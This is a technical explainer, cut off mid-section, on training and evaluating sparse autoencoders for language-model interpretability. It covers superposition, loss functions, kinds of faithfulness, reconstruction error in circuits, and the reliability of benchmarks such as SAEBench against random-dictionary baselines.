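# Training Sparse Autoencoders to Be Faithful to a Model's Computation

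## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what can it be faithful to?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a combination of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs mostly on language models. They think each direction may represent a concept that the model uses, such as a topic, a punctuation mark or a refusal to answer. The method comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to describe natural images with a few basis patterns. It spread to language models in 2023 and is still widely used. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. They kept the encoder and decoder from early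 SAEs and changed only the sparsity rule.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it outputs a probability for every possible next token. On the way it computes, for each token and at each layer, a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central activation is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

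$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here attention moves information between tokens, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The stream at any layer is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The stream has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many SAE experiments use.

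Reading those coordinates one at a time does not work well. A neuron, meaning a single unit in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Single coordinates in the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read it would change the coordinates without changing the model's outputs.

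The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is anything the model represents or uses. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

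Reading along one direction also picks up whatever is active along the directions that overlap with it, which is called interference. It causes few errors when features are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-off features stored in a single number as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The number is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is independently on 5% of the time, this happens on average once in 400 inputs.

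Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. The hypothesis still provides the working assumption behind SAEs, which is that an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large set, and that a method favouring sparse sums may recover the set. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), which made the approach widely known, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such directions.

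### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code $z$ has $n$ entries, called latents, where $n is usually at least several times $d$. Each latent has a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space, and these columns form the dictionary. The output $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus a constant. Older sparse-coding methods searched for the best code for every new input, while an SAE's encoder computes a code in a single pass, which makes it practical to encode billions of activations.

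The standard loss, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used it, has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 term, the sum of the latents' absolute values, penalises codes with many or large entries, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Ideally the loss would penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. Most implementations also hold every dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise, halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty and leave the output unchanged.

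For example, an SAE for activations with two coordinates might have three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Its encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.1 for each latent, and its decoder has no bias. For the activation $x$ = (2, 0.5), the encoder computes 1.9, 0.4 and −1.7. ReLU sets the last to zero, so the code is (1.9, 0.4, 0), and decoding gives 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 0.4). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.48. A different activation, (−1.2, −1.6), switches on only the third latent.

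Without the biases, the code for (2, 0.5) becomes (2, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect, but the loss rises to 0.50. Because of the L1 penalty, understating every latent a little lowers the loss, an effect known as shrinkage.

The TopK variant avoids this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted it to language models and trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

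$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The decoder adds the same $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ back at the end. Because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, no penalty is needed. In the small example, again without biases, $k = 2$ reproduces (2, 0.5) exactly, and $k = 1$ gives (2, 0) with a squared error of 0.25. Several other sparsity rules exist, and most keep the same reconstruction term.

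### Four measurements

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Reconstruction error, or MSE, is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, averaged over many tokens. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means reconstruction no better than that guess. One minus this ratio is the fraction of variance explained. Researchers can compute all of these from stored activations without running the model again.

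The other two measurements require running the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. Loss increase is how much this substitution raises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports a cross-entropy of 3.139 for GPT-2 small on its test text. Inserting a conventionally trained SAE with an L0 of about 69 at layer 6 raised it by 0.145, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual next tokens fell by about 13.5%.

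KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, and the model with the SAE gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives two candidate tokens 0.7 and 0.3, and the SAE changes this to 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence is about 0.08. If the second token happens to be the correct one, the loss on that token goes down, although the SAE has plainly disturbed the model. Loss increase measures damage to performance, and KL divergence measures any departure from the original predictions.

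### Four things called faithfulness

When researchers call an SAE faithful, they can mean that its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to the activation vector $x$, which they measure with reconstruction error. They can also mean that the model gives nearly the same outputs with the SAE inserted as without it. This is called output faithfulness, and they measure it with loss increase and KL divergence.

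A claim about a single latent requires that the latent have the causal role its label implies. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses that direction to complete words such as "let's". Barez and colleagues list three such checks: whether switching a latent off removes the behaviour (necessity), whether switching on that latent alone produces it (sufficiency), and whether the effect is confined to the concept in question (specificity). An SAE can do well on average output and still contain many latents that fail these checks.

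The most demanding sense of faithfulness concerns the model's intermediate steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains mechanistic faithfulness by analogy with sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list by different procedures. Olah is mainly concerned with transcoders, sparse networks that stand in for part of a model's computation by predicting a component's output from its input. He considers the requirement less strict for a dictionary for a single activation, which can be awkward for describing the computation and still be a valid account of what the activation contains. The same requirement applies to an SAE when people trace a chain of causes through its latents, or when the layers above process its output by a new route. Shi and colleagues also treat functional substitution, causal use and mechanistic faithfulness as separate levels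 of evidence, none of which guarantees the next.

An invented example shows how output faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness can differ. Let an activation have three coordinates $(p, q, r)$. The first is 1 if the text has mentioned a river, and the second is 1 if the current word is "bank". The third is added directly to the score for "erosion" as the next word. The model uses this coordinate in other contexts, but it is 0 here. A neuron in the next layer computes $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, which is 1 only when both conditions hold, and the final score for "erosion" is $s + r$.

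Now we insert an SAE with one latent, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, and the dictionary direction $(0, 0, 1)$. It always outputs $(0, 0, z)$.

| Original activation | Original $s$ | Original score | SAE output | $s$ with SAE | Score with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

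The scores agree on every input, so loss increase and KL divergence are both zero. But the neuron that combines the two conditions in the original model never fires once the SAE is in place, because the SAE combines them itself and sends the result along the direct line. Deleting the neuron $s$ would expose this, since the original model would stop predicting "erosion" and the model with the SAE would still predict it. Switching the latent off would not expose it, because the score would drop from 1 to 0, as it should for an important latent.

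Braun and colleagues warn that a latent may exploit a later transformation that the original network leaves unused or reserves for other purposes. Comparing outputs is a behavioural test, and as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes, such a test supports conclusions about the original network only as far as behaviour can distinguish between the candidate explanations. The problem can also arise without a contrived construction. In a toy model with known ground truth, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that transcoders spanning several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

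The SAE in the table would score badly on the standard loss, because its squared error averages 1.25 over the four inputs. This loss directly trains only one of the four kinds of faithfulness, faithfulness to the activation vector. If $\hat{x}$ equals $x$, every later layer computes what it did before, so the output is faithful too. Otherwise, the effect on the output depends on where the error lies, which the loss doesn't measure.

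Even a perfect reconstruction is only weak evidence about the causal role of latents or the model's steps, because many dictionaries can produce it. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with so many latents that each activation gets its own would reconstruct perfectly without explaining anything. In the small example, suppose the model uses the two coordinates of (2, 0.5) as separate features. A dictionary with a single direction along (2, 0.5) also reconstructs that activation exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2.06 instead of 2.5, so on this input the standard loss is lower for the latent that merges the two features. Neither term of the loss involves the model's later layers, so the loss is the same whether those layers use the two coordinates separately or together.

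## Why can a good reconstruction miss what the model uses?

Local training means training an SAE only on reconstruction error and sparsity at its own layer. Braun and colleagues argued in 2024 that an SAE trained this way may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the model's computation.

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so it must leave something out. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with an average squared size of $s^2$ when active. Omitting it adds about $p s^2$ to the mean squared error. If the output changes with slope $g$ along the feature's direction, the omission also adds about $p s^2 g^2$ to the squared output error, for small changes. Local training ignores $g$, so it assigns latents to whatever is frequent and large in the activations, which depends on the text as well as on the model. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo,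 Wilson and colleagues (2024) warn that this could create an illusion of interpretability, because latents could match common concepts in the training text that are unimportant to the model's decisions.

For example, suppose activations vary along two independent directions, with variances 9 and 1. The output changes by 0.1 per unit along the high-variance direction and by 2 per unit along the low-variance direction. The SAE can represent only one of these directions.

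| Direction dropped | Squared error in the activation | Squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| High-variance | 9 | 0.1² × 9 = 0.09 |
| Low-variance | 1 | 2² × 1 = 4 |

Local training keeps the high-variance direction, since dropping the other direction adds only 1 to the reconstruction error. The resulting SAE explains 90% of the variance in the activations but only about 2% of the variance in the output.

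An SAE trained for reconstruction can miss what the model uses if it has too little capacity to represent every direction and a direction with less variance has more effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found one direction in GPT-2 small that had little effect on the output. A locally trained SAE represented it accurately, while one trained to match the model's outputs and later activations did not. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

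### When one direction dominates

Real activations can be far more lopsided than 9 to 1. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. A single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If its share is $w$ and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

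$$\frac{\text{fraction of variance unexplained outside the direction}}{\text{fraction of variance unexplained overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The dominant direction also uses up active latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of an SAE's 64 active latents pointed at least slightly along it. Unlike the high-variance direction in the example, the dominant direction matters to the model, because massive activations help control where attention goes. Delisle and Tan therefore subtracted it before training and added it back to the SAE's output. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the loss increase by up to 44% and the error outside the direction by 0.8% to 33.9%.

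Not all SAEs have this problem. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, the fraction of variance unexplained was only slightly higher outside the dominant direction than overall. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalise each activation before encoding it.

### Errors of equal size, unequal damage

Olmo and colleagues added random vectors of various lengths to activations in GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's cross-entropy loss. Length correlated only weakly with this change, and the effect of a perturbation could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude with its direction. A better predictor was $|\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \cdot \delta|$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation. It worked best in later layers and for small perturbations, and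 Olmo and colleagues later used such gradients to train SAEs. Squared error is therefore a poor guide to the damage from random perturbations, although the errors of a trained SAE are not random.

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

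Shrinkage did not explain the gap, since rescaling the original activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect. Errors building up over many tokens did not explain it either, because a gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token. At layer 6, which Gurnee examined more closely, many reconstructions did about as much harm as the random points, and many others did much more.

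Gurnee also suspected that the random points were a poor comparison. If activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the other 500, about half of a random error's squared length has little effect.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the original gap, then tried more realistic perturbations. Some pointed along the difference between two real activations, and others along the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. At equal distance, these generally changed the output about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

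This removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful. It also suggests that the example with two directions is too pessimistic for GPT-2. In that example, a perturbation with the same mix of directions as the activations would cause about a tenth as much squared output error as an SAE error of equal length. Lee and Heimersheim found no such gap. They also found that realistic perturbations changed the output more than uniformly random ones did, so in GPT-2 the directions with more variance tend to matter more, although this can still fail for particular features.

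Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They gradually moved activations towards other real activations, and then towards the SAE reconstructions of those activations. The model's output began to change sharply at almost the same point in both cases, but there was a small, systematic difference, which they took as a sign that the reconstructions lose some information.

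### Unexplained error in circuits

An SAE that does modest damage on average can still miss information that a particular task needs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in circuits, the parts of a model's computation that produce a particular behaviour. They split each activation in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, into the SAE's reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, and treated the error as a node in the circuit alongside the latents.

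They defined a node's effect using two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect is how much the log-probability of "are" relative to "is" would change if the node had its value from the plural prompt while the model processed the singular one. Computing this separately for every node would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement. SAE errors made up only 1–15% of the activation variance, yet removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing the error nodes from attention and MLP outputs did less harm. With better SAEs, a smaller share of the effect generally passed through error nodes.

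An SAE can explain more of the variance than another and still raise the loss more. Among these SAEs, the residual stream SAE after layer 1 explained 85% of the variance and raised the loss by 0.45, while the one after layer 3 explained 96% and raised it by 0.58. The comparison is rough because the layers and L0 values differ.

Errors also accumulate when researchers insert SAEs at many places at once. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, the combined errors nearly destroy the model's performance. Adding each SAE's error back restores the original activations exactly, but then a worse SAE doesn't lower performance, because the added errors carry whatever information its latents miss.

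Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *Circuit Tracing* with transcoders that span several layers. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They had limited these prompts to cases where the original model was correct but less than 80% confident. To study a given prompt, they added the transcoder's errors back so that the outputs matched exactly. These errors appear in their graphs as nodes with no incoming connections, so the graphs can't show what caused them.

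A preliminary study from 2025, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, examined what the errors contribute. It used Google's Gemma 2 2B and prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". The researchers set nearly all the residual stream error nodes at the last token to their average values, which left 13% of the model's performance on the task. Returning about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their usual values restored performance to 75–85%.

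Much of the missing information therefore feeds into features that later SAEs capture. The errors might contain features that the earlier SAEs missed, or partial results of a calculation that the model spreads over several layers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it covers only one grammatical task. Braun and colleagues suggest that error nodes account for so much of the effect because local training wastes capacity on unimportant features. This is possible, but SAEs could also miss such a calculation for other reasons.

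### Would local training find the true features anyway?

Braun and colleagues doubt that real activations are sums of a small, fixed set of features. They accept that if they were, an accurate SAE should find all of the features, including the ones that affect the output most. Their evidence is feature splitting, in which a larger and sparser dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones. Separate latents for each month might replace a single latent for dates. The list of possible latents then has no clear end, and an SAE can keep reducing squared error by making distinctions that hardly affect the output.

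Local training can fail even when a fixed set of features exists. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known, equally frequent features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK found only 3. In a harder setting, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. The paper attributes this result to the reconstruction loss's bias towards the most frequent features. Training on outputs would not remove that bias by itself, because its loss also averages over tokens.

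An SAE with too few active latents can also reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared trained SAEs with one built from the true features of a toy model. When L0, the number of active latents, was lower than the true number of active features, the trained SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the correct SAE by mixing features together. A researcher choosing between them on squared error would reject the correct one.

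Local training also has theoretical support. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the gap between the usual SAE loss and a loss that directly measures recovery of the true features, and shows that this gap vanishes when the features are extremely sparse. Local training may therefore work well for very rare features if the SAE has enough latents and a suitable L0. Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so it is hard to check how often these conditions hold.

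### How much of the error is avoidable?

Some of the error has a simple structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that linear functions of the original activation could predict about half of the variance in the error vector for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In many of the SAEs, they could also predict over 90% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

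In the middle layers, increasing the number of latents at a fixed L0 reduced the linearly predictable part of the error but left the rest roughly constant. A more thorough search for the best code for each activation barely changed this remainder, so larger dictionaries alone may never remove it. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error raised the loss of Gemma 2 9B roughly in proportion to their size. This gives some support to local training, since reducing either part should help the model on average.

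The linearly predictable part of an SAE's error may include ordinary features that a general SAE has no room for. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. On that text, their errors were smaller than Gemma Scope's and less linearly predictable. Briefly training an existing SAE further on the model's outputs may also correct some of the damage.

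## How is faithfulness measured, and which measures can mislead?

Squared error is a poor guide to what a model uses, so researchers usually support claims of better faithfulness with other measures. Some measures compare the model's outputs with and without the SAE. Others remove latents and record what changes, or check whether latents match concepts that people chose in advance. An SAE can score well on each of these measures and still lack the kind of faithfulness a particular use requires.

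### Loss recovered

Loss increase and KL divergence test output faithfulness. Papers often rescale the loss increase into a score called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal cross-entropy, $H^*$ is its cross-entropy with the SAE inserted, and $H_0$ is its cross-entropy when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that raises cross-entropy as much as the zeros do scores 0.

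Replacing a layer's activations with zeros can raise the loss so much that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. In GPT-2 small, the conventional SAE that Braun and colleagues tested raised the loss by 0.145 from 3.139. If zeros raised it to 10, that SAE would recover 97.9% of the loss, and an SAE that increased the loss by twice as much would still recover 95.8%. At a layer where zeros raised the loss only to 5, the same increase of 0.145 would give 92.2%. Loss recovered is therefore hard to compare between layers or models, and the plain loss increase is easier to interpret.

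Unlike KL divergence, both can also hide changes that cancel out between tokens. All three compare only outputs, so the SAE in the "erosion" example would get a perfect score on each.

### Ablation measures

To find out whether particular latents matter, researchers ablate them, which means setting them to zero, and measure the effect. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, use two scores of this kind. For a given prompt, let $\ell_0$ be the logit (the raw score) of the target token when the SAE's full reconstruction is in place. Let $\ell_{\setminus m}$ be the logit after ablating the top $m$ latents, and $\ell_\varnothing$ the logit after ablating all of them. Then normalised comprehensiveness and normalised AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) are

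$$\mathrm{nComp} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus 32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|}, \qquad \mathrm{nAOPC} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{m \in \{1,2,4,\dots,128\}} \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus m}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|}$$

The second score averages over eight values of $m$, so it depends less on the arbitrary choice of any single value. Both scores test necessity, and a high score means that a few latents account for much of the SAE's effect on the token.

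Neither score is a percentage. Comprehensiveness, for example, exceeds 1 when the latents left after removing the top 32 push the logit below its value with no latents. If the logit is 10 with all latents, 4 with none and 1 without the top 32, comprehensiveness is (10 − 1)/(10 − 4) = 1.5. Lim and colleagues report values as high as 1.946, and it is unclear whether higher is better above 1. In one of their comparisons, normalised AOPC could not separate four of the seven methods, which all scored 1.000.

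A more serious weakness is that $\ell_0$ comes from the model with the SAE already inserted, and neither formula uses the original model. An SAE that changes the model's prediction can therefore score well if a few latents drive the new prediction.

Lim and colleagues' results show that training can improve an ablation score while making the change in loss worse, or the reverse. On recent web text, retraining an SAE for Pythia-1.4B raised comprehensiveness from 1.536 to 1.681, but it also raised the absolute change in loss from 0.022 to 0.056. On prompts designed to induce hallucinations, fine-tuning a transcoder for GPT-2 small reduced the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.011, but it also reduced comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.579. A paper that reported only the measure that improved could present either result as an improvement.

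### The SAEBench tasks

SAEBench adds tests based on human concepts. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and many later papers report SAEBench scores.

**Automated interpretability.** A language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A latent can score perfectly even if the model being studied doesn't use its direction.

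For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, **sparse probing** finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means a single latent tracks the concept. But an SAE with tens of thousands of latents may contain a good match by chance, and the classifier may use information that the model never uses. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.

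**Absorption.** Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by having its "pig" latent also represent "mammal" and leaving the "mammal" latent off for pigs. The "mammal" latent then has exceptions that its label doesn't mention. SAEBench tests for this in latents that detect a word's first letter, by finding tokens where the main latents for the letter fail to detect it and others compensate. This checks whether labels are accurate, but only for one family of simple concepts. Because sparsity causes absorption, an SAE may also score better just by having more active latents.

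**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession improves.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a classifier for each of several classes. It ablates the latents most relevant to one class and measures whether that class's classifier loses more accuracy than the others do.

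SCR and TPP both give higher scores to SAEs that keep concepts in separate groups of latents. Both tests ablate latents and measure the effect on a classifier that researchers trained. Neither runs the rest of the language model, so a high score does not show that the model uses those latents, even though the ablation makes the tests look causal.

**RAVEL** runs the model with edited latents. For example, it encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The cause score measures whether the intended attribute changed, the isolation score measures whether the others stayed the same, and the final score is their average.

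RAVEL comes closest to testing the causal role of latents, but its trained mask can pick out a useful combination of latents even if no single latent has a clear meaning. The overall score also averages cause and isolation, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5, from 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation.

Using a different test can reverse the ranking of SAE designs. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but substantially better at separating concepts.

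### How reliable are the scores?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of these tests. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how much two SAEs, each tested once, must differ in score before the difference is likely to be more than noise.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
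|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

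These figures cover only the noise in the test, and retraining the SAE with a new seed adds more. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them repeatedly during training. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and the final RAVEL score. On several others, including some SCR and TPP settings, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a paper trains each variant only once, the best score it reports may therefore be due to luck.

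A more serious problem with SCR and TPP is that both scores fell as training went on when 500 latents were ablated, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. In another comparison, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even with 10 latents ablated. These drops alone don't prove that the tests are wrong, because local training can favour the wrong features, so an SAE could really become worse in some respects. But Chanin also checked SCR on artificial data with known features, and with many latents ablated it was negatively correlated with how well the SAE had recovered those features. He advises against using either test.

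The remaining tests agree with one another when SAEs are very different, but among the similar Matryoshka variants, the average rank correlation between test scores was only 0.08. Most new training methods make small changes, so agreement on similar SAEs matters most to people comparing these methods.

### Random dictionaries and random models

A low-noise test can still measure the wrong thing. One way to check is to run the test on an SAE that has had little chance to learn the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with three baselines. The first fixes the dictionary directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The second fixes the encoder's directions and trains the rest. The third, called soft-frozen, trains each dictionary direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

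The table gives results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
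| Random dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In automated interpretability, the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is sound, but "match" is too strong for some of the results. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Chance on probing is 0.5, so the random dictionary, at 0.692, achieves most of the trained SAE's gain over chance, at 0.721, but the trained SAE leads more clearly with five latents.

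The soft-frozen baseline is also not purely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that point. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a feature much more closely than a random direction typically would, though not fully. When the researchers tightened the similarity limit from 0.8 to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.691 and the RAVEL score to 0.681, while the score for probing with one latent fell only to 0.637.

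RAVEL gave little information in the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Every SAE there scored between about 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or not. An edit with no effect would score close to this, so the small gaps are weak evidence that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these SAEs from those of trained models, probably because even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives. A latent can respond consistently to a word or a type of text, and a language model can describe that pattern correctly. The score then reflects regularities in the text,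 because the network has no learned computation for the latent to be faithful to.

### Do interpretable latents have more useful effects?

People often use SAEs to steer a model, which means adding a latent's dictionary direction to the activation so that the model writes about the corresponding concept. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six values of L0, each with about 16,000 latents.

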